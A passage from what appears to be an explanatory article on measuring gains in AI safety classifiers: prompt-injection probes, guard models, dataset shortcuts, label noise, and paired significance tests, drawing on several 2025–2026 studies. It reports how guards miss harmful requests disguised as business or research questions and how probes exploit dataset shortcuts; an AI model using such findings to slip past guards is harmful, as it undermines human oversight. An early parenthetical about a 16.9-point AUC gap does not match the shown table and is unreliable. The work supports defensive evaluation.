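| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three figures is probably slightly off.)

In cross-validation, the probe on the smallest Qwen model scores 0.2 points higher than the probe on Llama, but on unfamiliar datasets it scores 8.3 points lower. A paper that used only cross-validation could therefore have reported a small gain for the much weaker probe.

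Fomin's explanation starts with the make-up of the benchmark, which has 17 datasets after two similar ones are merged. Six contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. For example, the company emails in the Enron dataset all count as harmless. A probe can use a dataset shortcut to do well on them, learning that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless without learning anything about attacks.

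Given the datasets' sizes and class shares, a rule that ignored the prompt's text and scored it by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97. If it chose each dataset's more common class, it would be right about 90% of the time. Any probe that can recognize the datasets could therefore get most of the way to 0.996, and gains between good probes in cross-validation come from the small remainder.

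Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that produced the AUCs of 0.996 and 0.912, while always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time. It was right 96.6% of the time using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero and each meant to represent one concept.

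Fomin also looked for individual features that work as shortcuts. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing from training, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

A retention near 1 means a feature keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is missing. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. If features with a retention below 0.5 count as shortcuts, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama are shortcuts, as are 22 of 50 on Gemma. On Llama, the share rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

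Fomin is right not to claim that shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Removing the 14 features from the Llama probe changed its pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for the loss. Datasets with both classes can also show large gaps. On jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On safeguard, which also has both classes, the gap was only 1.2 points.

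In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. This lowered average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.75 points, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of injections and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too, which makes the shortcut hard to remove.

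Part of the gap may also come from pooling. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between rounds. If one probe gives consistently higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. But AUC can't be computed separately for the 11 datasets that contain only one class, and an operator using a single threshold would be affected by the same shifts in scores.

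### Gains between guards on new sources

Guard models show the same sensitivity. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine public sources into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations they relabelled with one list of 15 harm categories. They kept two sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, out of training. Their system, RouteGuard, sends each conversation to one or more small guards that specialize in one area of harm. They compared it with ordinary guards they fine-tuned on the same data.

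| Guard | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 0.915 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 0.913 | 0.369 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.905 | 0.661 |

On held-out sources, RouteGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard grows from 0.2 points to 29.4, while its lead over Llama Guard shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2. The large gain therefore depends on which guard is the baseline. The gain over Qwen3Guard does reflect a real difference in harm caught, since the reported accuracy and F1 imply that RouteGuard caught about 850 harmful conversations among the 6,663 from held-out sources, and Qwen3Guard about 360.

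New sources also differ from each other. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on one familiar set and three unfamiliar ones. The table compares DeBERTa, a text encoder, with TF-IDF, a much simpler method that counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones.

| Test set | Macro F1, TF-IDF | Macro F1, DeBERTa | DeBERTa's gain in macro F1 | DeBERTa's gain in AUC |
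|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.595 | 0.935 | +33.9 | +9.1 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.496 | 0.753 | +25.7 | +18.1 |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 0.808 | 0.731 | −7.7 | −4.5 |
| Qualifire injection benchmark | 0.673 | 0.637 | −3.6 | +7.2 |

The simpler method scores higher on the set with harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that the attacks in that set contain telltale words, so counting words is enough to detect them. The results are averages over three training samples, and scores on that set varied by about 6 points between samples, so the 7.7-point loss is less certain than the 25.7-point gain.

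On Qualifire, DeBERTa ranks prompts better but has a lower macro F1, probably because its threshold was set on 149 validation prompts from the familiar sources.

### Public and newly written prompts

A guard model's training data may include public test prompts, so some researchers write their own. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

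Young reports accuracy, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. According to the paper's totals, 38% of the public prompts are harmless but only 7% of the new ones are. The table therefore also includes an estimate of recall, which assumes that each guard was as accurate on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop in points | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
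|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
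| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

The paper's list of drops leaves out the tenth guard, a community version of the original Llama Guard that caught only 4.5% of the harmful prompts overall.

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, although its recall hardly changed. It labels nearly every prompt safe, so its accuracy is much higher when many of the prompts are harmless. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell because it missed far more of the harmful prompts, with recall down by about 60 points. Qwen3Guard leads Llama Guard 3 1B by 30 points of accuracy on the public prompts but trails it by 17 on the new ones.

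Young suggests that guards may have memorized public prompts but notes that the data can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. A guard could miss this even if it had never seen a public benchmark, and some operators would consider the question harmless. New prompts in the style of the public ones would help separate memorization from difficulty. The margin of error on the new prompts is 8.2 points either way. Young also chose attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

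### The policy behind the labels

Whether a prompt is harmful depends on the policy used to judge it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two guard models that read a written policy and decide whether a text breaks it. OpenAI trained them from its general-purpose gpt-oss models and compared six models on three tests.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
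|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.463 | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.436 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 0.522 | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.432 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.325 | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.321 | 0.787 | 0.759 |

The larger safeguard model beats gpt-oss-120b, the model it came from, by 13.8 points on the first test but only 2.5 and 2.6 points on the other two. It beats gpt-5-thinking by 3.1 points on the first two tests but trails it by 1.7 points on ToxicChat.

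Part of the 13.8-point gain comes from the scoring rule. In the multi-policy test, the model receives several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if the verdicts on all of them are right. If a model judges each of k policies correctly with probability a, independently of the others, its score is aᵏ. OpenAI doesn't give k. With five policies, scores of 0.463 and 0.325 would correspond to accuracies of 85.7% and 79.9% on single policies, a difference of 5.8 points. With ten policies, the difference would be 3.2 points. The gain in skill may therefore be similar to the gains on the other tests, but enlarged by the scoring rule.

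OpenAI also used different policy text for each test set. For the 2022 moderation set, which it had released itself, it used its internal policies, one of them adapted to later changes. For ToxicChat, it used a short prompt based on some of those policies. If this prompt doesn't match the ToxicChat labels well, a model that follows it closely will lose more points than one that relies on a general sense of what is toxic. That could explain why the safeguard models trail gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat, but OpenAI didn't test this.

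A mismatch between a guard's policy and the test's policy counts as error even when the guard makes no mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful under its own policy. Guard A follows a different policy perfectly. This policy allows 30 of the 200, such as violent fiction, and forbids 40 of the other 800, such as requests for medical advice. A therefore has 170 catches and 40 false alarms, and its F1 is

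2 × 170 / (200 + 210) = 0.829.

Guard B was trained on the test's policy, but it misses 20 harmful prompts and raises 20 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.90. Its 7-point lead over A comes entirely from the choice of policy. If the labels followed A's policy, A would have an F1 of 1.

Such mismatches are likely in any comparison of guards from different companies. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, was produced in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. One NVIDIA guard ran with its standard list of 23 harm categories, which includes profanity, copyright violations and unauthorized advice. The gpt-oss-safeguard models ran with a policy written by Artificial Analysis, which lists nine kinds of harm and treats everything else as safe. If a user swears at a chatbot without threatening or harassing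 anyone, the NVIDIA guard should flag the message and the gpt-oss-safeguard models should let it pass. Whether the test set labels the message safe or unsafe, a guard that followed its instructions will be marked wrong.

Artificial Analysis used the same policy on all three of its test sets, which prevents anyone from tuning the policy to a particular set. The policy may still fit some sets better than others. Giving each policy-following guard the instructions that the human labellers used would measure skill more directly, but guards with a fixed policy couldn't use them. Researchers can include those guards by also reporting results on the categories that all the policies share.

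The GuardZoo results suggest that training guards on a common labelling policy can greatly reduce the differences between their scores. Eight ordinary guards had F1 scores between 0.252 and 0.802 before fine-tuning. After Mo and colleagues fine-tuned each of them on GuardZoo's labels, the scores lay between 0.898 and 0.914, so the spread shrank from 55 points to less than 2. Learning the labelling policy probably accounts for much of the narrowing. But Qwen3Guard's score on held-out sources shows that the guards also learned other regularities of the sources, so policy mismatch can't explain the whole spread.

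### Averaging over benchmarks

Papers often summarize many test sets in one average, and the weights can decide which guard comes first. Artificial Analysis averaged F1 over 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. It gave the three sets equal weight so that ToxicChat wouldn't dominate. With equal weights, one XSTest prompt counts about as much as 11 ToxicChat prompts. If the sets were weighted by size, ToxicChat would make up 70% of the average and XSTest 6%. The table shows how the choice of weights could affect two invented guards.

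| | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | XSTest | Equal weights | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.847 | 0.771 |
| Guard B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.827 | 0.790 |

A leads by 2.0 points when the test sets are weighted equally, and B leads by 1.8 when they are weighted by size. A is better at telling dangerous prompts from those that only sound dangerous, and B is better on messages from real chatbot users. Neither weighting is right for every operator, but an operator whose traffic resembles ToxicChat should care most about the ToxicChat column.

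The same reversal can occur with real scores. In OpenAI's results, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b leads gpt-5-thinking by 0.7 points in average F1 on the two public sets (0.811 versus 0.804). Weighting the sets by their number of prompts (1,680 in the moderation set and 5,083 in ToxicChat) puts gpt-5-thinking ahead by 0.5 points.

Even the size of a benchmark can vary between papers. The WildGuard paper evaluated its model on 2,853 prompts from ToxicChat. With that many prompts, the two OpenAI models would be within 0.1 points of each other. In that version, 13% of the prompts were harmful, compared with only about 7% in the version Artificial Analysis used, so the same guard would have a lower F1 on the Artificial Analysis version.

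A single large dataset can also produce most of an average gain. When Fomin compared probes on Llama, the probe that used raw activations was 7.3 points more accurate than the one that used sparse features, averaged over 17 datasets weighted by size. The largest dataset, BIPIA, contributed 5.3 of those points, because the raw-activation probe was 63.1% accurate on it and the sparse-feature probe 26.1%. With equal weights, the average gain was 4.2 points.

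Equal weights can also give one task extra influence if several columns measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a leaderboard has one column each for English prompts, English replies, and translations of the same prompts into four other languages. Guard A scores 88 on the English prompts, 86 on the replies and 70 on each translation. Guard B scores 82 on the English prompts, 78 on the replies and 78 on each translation. Averaged over the six columns, B leads by 3.0 points, 78.7 to 75.7. If the four translations count as one column, A leads by 2.0 points, 81.3 to 79.3. A is clearly better for a service with only English-speaking users. For a multilingual service, the better guard depends on the languages its users write in.

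Saturated tests, on which every system scores near the maximum, shrink the average gain. If two guards both score about 0.99 on seven of ten benchmarks and differ by 5 points on the other three, the average gain is 1.5 points. The average is also 1.5 points if a guard gains 24 points on one benchmark and loses 1 point on each of the other nine. These two results would lead to different decisions, so a paper should print the score on every benchmark.

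OpenAI's report includes a clear example of saturation, though in chat replies rather than classification. OpenAI measured how often its models avoided unsafe replies on an old test set and a harder new one. On the old set, gpt-oss-120b averaged 99.4% across the categories and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b averaged 98.6%, a difference of 0.8 points. On the new set, they averaged 88.2% and 85.0%, a difference of 3.2 points. OpenAI says the old set no longer gives a useful signal and plans to stop publishing results on it.

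Fomin observes the same effect when comparing testing methods. Several collections of harmless prompts are so easy that accuracy stays near 100% whether or not the probe has trained on them. They pull the average gap between the two cases towards zero and hide much larger gaps on other datasets.

### Random errors in the labels

Test labels contain mistakes, and random mistakes make gains look smaller. Suppose half the items are harmful and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the text. AUC compares an item labelled harmful with an item labelled harmless, and there are three cases:

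- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − η)². The classifier puts the pair in the right order with probability AUC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability η². The pair is reversed, so the classifier appears to be right with probability 1 − AUC.
- One label is wrong, with probability 2η(1 − η). Both items then belong to the same true class, and the classifier appears to be right half the time.

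Adding the three cases gives

measured AUC = (1 − η)²·AUC + η²(1 − AUC) + η(1 − η) = AUC(1 − 2η) + η.

Every gain therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, and even a perfect classifier can't score above 1 − η on average.

| Labels flipped | Highest possible AUC | True AUC 0.95 | True AUC 0.96 | Measured gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.960 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.914 | 0.9 |
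| 10% | 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.6 |

With 10% of labels flipped, a gain loses a fifth of its size and the highest possible AUC is 0.90.

The damage is greater when harmful items are rare, because most of the wrong labels then fall on harmless items. Let p be the share of items labelled harmful that really are harmful, and q the share of items labelled harmless that really are harmful. The same argument gives

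measured AUC = 1/2 + (p − q)(AUC − 1/2).

If 7% of the items are harmful and 5% of the labels are flipped at random, only 59% of the items labeled harmful are truly harmful, along with 0.4% of those labeled harmless. Measured AUC gains shrink by about 42%, compared with 10% on a balanced set with the same label noise, and the highest possible AUC is 0.79.

These limits are also a check on high scores. Fomin's benchmark is nearly balanced, so a cross-validated AUC of 0.996 allows at most about 0.4% random label errors. Either the labels are almost perfect or the probe can predict some of the errors. The second is plausible because the benchmark labels every prompt in some datasets as malicious. If a few of those prompts are harmless, a probe that recognizes the dataset will reproduce the wrong labels and score higher for it.

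### Labels that favour one classifier

Label errors that follow a pattern can make one of two equally good guards score higher than the other. This can happen when a language model writes the labels and one guard comes from the same model family or was trained on that model's verdicts, because that guard is likely to make the same mistakes as the model.

Suppose a guard makes E real errors on a test set, the labels contain L errors, and S items are in both groups. On those S items the guard agrees with the wrong label, so the test counts its verdict as correct. The number of errors the test counts is

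E + L − 2S.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, 60 of them wrongly labelled, and two guards each make 100 real errors, so both have a true accuracy of 90%. Guard A is related to the model that labelled the prompts and makes 40 of the same 60 errors. Guard B makes 10 of them. Measured against these labels, A has 80 errors and B has 140, which gives accuracies of 92% and 86%. A appears to be 6 points better although the guards are equally accurate. Adding more prompts labelled the same way would only make the estimate of this false gain more precise.

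The way GuardZoo was labelled reduces this risk. Mo and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, three models from different companies, label every conversation. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on whether the conversation was safe and, if it wasn't, on the categories of harm. The models agreed on 20,133 of the 32,460 conversations (62%), and human annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327.

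Under this rule, no human decides the cases where all three models agree, so a model's mistake enters the labels only if the other two make it too. A guard trained on data from similar language models could make the same mistakes and have them scored as correct.

The 38% that went to human annotators includes conversations that two models both labeled unsafe but put in different categories, so it isn't the rate of disagreement about safety. More than a third of the unsafe conversations have several categories. The paper doesn't report how many of the original datasets' labels changed, so it can't show how many were wrong. But because the labels are new, a guard's score on the ToxicChat part of GuardZoo isn't comparable with its score on the original ToxicChat.

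High agreement between annotators doesn't show that a label suits a particular operator. Young reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the 145 new prompts, where 0 means annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Since 93% of those prompts count as harmful, 0.89 corresponds to disagreement on about two prompts. Yet the set includes the question about the vendor database, which a company with many vendors might want its chatbot to answer.

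To check a small gain in accuracy, researchers need to relabel only the items on which the two guards differ, because a wrong label on any other item changes both scores equally. Suppose two guards differ on 90 of 2,000 prompts. According to the labels, the new guard is right on 55 of these and the old one on 35, a gain of 1.0 point. If human experts then find that 15 of the 55 labels are wrong, the new guard is right on 40 and the old one on 50, and the gain becomes a loss of 0.5 points. The experts should see the prompts without the original labels or the guards' verdicts, and they should check all 90, because checking only the new guard's apparent mistakes would favour it.

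## Telling a gain from chance

A gain can be partly luck even when every label is right and the test set suits the operator. The test set is a sample, and other prompts of the same kind would give slightly different scores. Training also depends on a random seed, so the same recipe gives a different classifier each time. Developers also try several variants and report one of them, and the best of several tends to be a lucky one. Using more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set, or vice versa.

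### Standard errors

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the classifier would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For an accuracy a on n independent items, it is √(a(1 − a)/n). Qwen3Guard, the most accurate guard in Young's comparison, was right on 85.3% of 1,445 prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 83.5% to 87.1%. The same formula works for recall, with n as the number of harmful items, and for the false-alarm rate, with n as the number of harmless ones.

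AUC needs a different formula. A set with 200 harmful and 200 harmless items has 40,000 pairs, but each item appears in 200 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. The usual approximation, by Hanley and McNeil (1982), is

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₊ × n₋),

where A is the AUC. Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful items both outscore one random harmless item, and Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful item outscores two random harmless ones. Hanley and McNeil estimate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.95 these are 0.905 and 0.926, and with 200 items of each kind

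SE = √(5.10/40,000) = 0.011.

The 95% interval is therefore about 2.2 points either way. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless items, the standard error is 0.015, which is larger than before even though the set has grown from 400 items to 1,000. Adding more harmless items would leave it at 0.015, however many were added, because there are only 100 harmful ones.

Suppose one classifier has an AUC of 0.95 and another has 0.96, each measured on its own set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless items. The standard errors of the two AUCs are 0.0113 and 0.0101, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0113² + 0.0101²) = 0.015. The gain of 0.01 is therefore smaller than the typical error in measuring it.

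### Comparing classifiers on the same items

Running both classifiers on the same items makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard prompt lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two scores have a correlation r from one test set to the next, the standard error of the difference is

√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ ).

In the example, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.015 to 0.007 with r = 0.8, and to 0.005 with r = 0.9. At r = 0.9, a one-point gain would be about two standard errors, just enough to reach the usual 5% significance level.

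Checking whether two separate intervals overlap loses this advantage. In Young's results, the interval for Qwen3Guard (83.4% to 87.1%) overlaps the one for WildGuard (80.8% to 84.8%), yet a paired test of the 2.5-point difference gives a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two guards were equally accurate.

The paired test was McNemar's, which uses only the items that exactly one classifier gets right. Let b be the number that only the new classifier gets right, and c the number that only the old one gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these items is like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a split between b and c at least as uneven as the observed one. Each of the four rows below shows a one-point gain on 1,000 items.

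| Only the new classifier right | Only the old classifier right | Gain in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 1.0 point | 0.37 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.0 point | 0.20 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.0 point | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 point | 0.002 |

A new classifier gets 10 more items right than the old one if it is right in 55 of their 100 disagreements, or in 15 of 20. A 55 to 45 split is common in 100 coin tosses, but a 15 to 5 split is rare in 20. To tell whether a gain is significant, a reader therefore needs the number of disagreements as well as the size of the gain and of the test set, and papers seldom report it. With fewer than six disagreements, no result can reach p < 0.05, even if all of them favour the new classifier.

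For larger counts, (b − c)²/(b + c) is a good approximation, and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. Young used this version. Qwen3Guard's lead over WildGuard is about 36 prompts, so p < 0.001 implies that exactly one of the two guards was right on at most about 125 of the 1,445 prompts.

Majhi and colleagues report how often pairs of classifiers that run on ordinary processors disagreed. On their main jailbreak test of 5,924 prompts, LightGBM was right on 94 prompts that the SVM using words and word pairs got wrong, and wrong on 54 that the SVM got right. LightGBM's accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points higher, but the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts (p = 0.0013). Adding short character sequences to the SVM's features made almost no difference to its accuracy. Only the original SVM was right on 40 prompts, and only the extended one was right on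 35 (p = 0.64).

Comparing more systems makes a false discovery more likely. Ten guards make 45 pairs, and if the guards were all equally accurate and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Young therefore divided the threshold by the number of pairs, a method called the Bonferroni correction, and required p < 0.0011. Majhi and colleagues compared five classifiers, which make ten pairs, so the same correction would require p < 0.005. LightGBM's lead over the word-only SVM would remain significant, but the word-only SVM's lead over a version using only character sequences (p = 0.029) would not.

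McNemar's test on all items compares accuracy, which counts missed harmful items and false alarms together, so it can miss a difference when one classifier makes fewer of one error but more of the other. Running the test on only the harmful items tests the difference in recall, and running it on only the harmless items tests the difference in false alarms.

### Intervals for F1 and AUC

F1 is a ratio of totals, not an average over items, so McNemar's test doesn't apply to it. The paired bootstrap does. It imitates drawing new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the one at hand:

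1. Draw n items at random from the n test items, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each item's label and both classifiers' verdicts together.
2. Calculate the F1 of each classifier on this sample, and subtract the old one from the new one.
3. Repeat this, typically 10,000 times.
4. Sort the differences. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

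Both classifiers must get the same sample in each round. Separate samples would bring back the luck that pairing removes.

The classifier from the first section caught 80 of 100 harmful prompts and raised 45 false alarms among 900 harmless ones. A new version catches 82 with the same false alarms, which raises F1 from 0.711 to 0.722. If the new version catches five prompts that the old one missed and misses three that the old one caught, the difference of two catches has a standard error of about √8, or 2.8 catches. Each catch adds about 0.57 points to F1, so the bootstrap interval for the gain would run from roughly −2 to +4 points.

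*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gives intervals of this kind for four guards that check an agent's actions on a computer before it carries them out. Three are prompted general-purpose models, and the fourth is DeAction, an existing guard for such agents, run here on Claude Sonnet 4.5. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | Difference in macro F1 |
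|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview minus GPT 5.1 | +16.6 ± 5.9 | +0.18 ± 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview minus Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +19.7 ± 5.2 | +0.20 ± 0.05 |
| GPT 5.1 minus Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.1 ± 6.2 | +0.02 ± 0.06 |
| GPT 5.1 minus DeAction | +5.3 ± 7.1 | +0.06 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 minus DeAction | +2.2 ± 5.6 | +0.04 ± 0.05 |

Gemini's lead is clearly too large to be due to chance in which actions were chosen, but the order of the other three is uncertain. GPT 5.1 leads Claude by 3.1 points because it was right on ten more actions. The width of the interval for that difference implies that only one of the two guards was right on about 105 actions. Because their mistakes differ so much, pairing narrows the interval less than usual. The paired interval is ± 6.2 points, compared with ± 7.5 if their separate intervals were combined as though they were independent.

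Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also had an agent carry out 45 complete tasks, with and without the Gemini guard. Unsafe completions fell from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). The guard prevented two unsafe completions and caused none. With only two tasks differing, p = 0.5, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

For AUC, the standard paired method is DeLong's test, which needs no resampling:

1. For each harmful item, calculate the share of harmless items it outscores, once with each classifier. Subtract the old share from the new one.
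2. For each harmless item, calculate the share of harmful items that outscore it, and subtract in the same way.
3. The average of the differences in step 1 is the gain in AUC. The average in step 2 is the same number.
4. Take the variance of the differences from step 1 and divide it by the number of harmful items. Do the same for step 2 with the number of harmless items. The square root of the sum is the standard error of the gain.
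5. Divide the gain by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The eight prompts from the section on AUC are enough to show the arithmetic. Correcting the mistake at the top of that list raised AUC from 0.733 to 0.800. One of the three harmful prompts now outscores one more harmless prompt, so the differences in step 1 are 0.2, 0 and 0. The differences in step 2 are 0.333 for one harmless prompt and 0 for the other four. Both lists average 0.067. Their variances are 0.0133 and 0.0222, and

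SE = √(0.0133/3 + 0.0222/5) = 0.094.

The gain is 0.7 standard errors, far from significant. Without pairing the standard error would be 0.27. (Eight prompts are too few for the 1.96 rule to be reliable, but the steps are the same for 8,000.)

### How many items a one-point gain needs

Before running a test, researchers can work out whether it has enough items to detect the gain they expect. Each item scores +1 if only the new classifier is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain in accuracy, g. If the classifiers disagree on a share d of the items, the variance of a score is d − g², which is close to d, so the standard error of the gain on a test of n items is about √(d/n).

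A measured gain is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that limit in 80% of repeated tests, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. This 80% is the test's power. Setting g = 2.80 × √(d/n) and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × d/g².

For a one-point gain and 10% disagreement, n = 7.85 × 0.10/0.0001 = 7,850 items.

| Disagreement | Items for a 1-point gain | Items for a 2-point gain | Items for a 3-point gain |
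|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 1,740 |

Few of the usual safety test sets are that large. With 10% disagreement and 80% power, these are the smallest gains in accuracy that some of them can detect:

| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, larger version | 5,083 | 1.2 points |
| ToxicChat, smaller version | 2,853 | 1.7 points |
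| WildGuardTest, prompts | 1,756 | 2.1 points |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 2.2 points |
| XSTest | 450 | 4.2 points |
| AegisSafetyTest | 359 | 4.7 points |
| HarmBench, prompts | 239 | 5.7 points |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 8.9 points |

Confirming a gain takes fewer items when the two classifiers disagree less often. LightGBM and the word-only SVM disagreed on only 2.5% of the prompts, so 5,924 prompts were enough to confirm a gain of 0.7 points. GPT 5.1 and Claude disagreed on about a third of the actions in OSGuard, so confirming a true gain of 3.1 points would take about 2,650 actions instead of 324.

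For a gain in recall, n is the number of harmful items. WildGuardTest has 810 harmful prompts, so if two classifiers disagree on 10% of them, the smallest detectable gain in recall is about 3.1 points.

Small test sets also exaggerate the gains they detect. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of 1,000 test items, the standard error of the measured gain is one point, so only a measured gain of about two points or more is significant. The test will detect a true gain of one point 17% of the time, and the measured gain will then be at least about twice the true one. If only significant results are published, papers that use small test sets will therefore overstate how much new methods improve on old ones.

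### Items that belong together

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Including every item in a test set ten times would add no information, but it would turn a split of 55 to 45 into 550 to 450 and lower the p-value from McNemar's test from 0.37 to 0.002.

Many safety test sets contain milder forms of this. Kramár and colleagues produced 17,108 jailbreak test prompts by applying a list of jailbreaks to a much smaller set of harmful requests. If one probe detects a request and another doesn't, the same is likely to happen with many versions of that request. This also applies to translations of one prompt, turns of one conversation and steps of one agent's task.

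Suppose a test set has 100 requests in ten versions each, and the item scores (+1, 0 or −1) have a correlation ρ between versions of the same request. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent items by the factor

1 + (10 − 1) × ρ.

With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. A standard error of 1.0 point rises to 1.9 points.

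The bootstrap can account for this if it draws whole groups. In step 1, the researcher draws 100 requests with replacement and includes all ten versions of each. The other steps stay the same. With only ten or so groups, the interval is unreliable.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan resampled individual actions, but 58 of the 324 actions came from runs of 45 tasks, which were derived from 40 originals, so their intervals are probably slightly too narrow.

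The right group to use for a confidence interval depends on the claim. It may be the request if the claim is about new prompts from familiar sources, but it is the dataset if the claim is about new sources. Fomin's benchmark has 105,000 prompts, so an interval based on single prompts would be very narrow, but only 17 datasets provide evidence of how a probe performs on a new source.

### Seeds in the Gemini probe study

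Nothing so far covers luck in training. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured it for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared designs by a weighted average of error rates over several datasets,

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the false-alarm rate on a harmless dataset or the share of attacks missed on a harmful one. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. With one dataset of each kind and rates of 0.2%, 10% and 10%, the weighted error would be (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/57 = 0.014.

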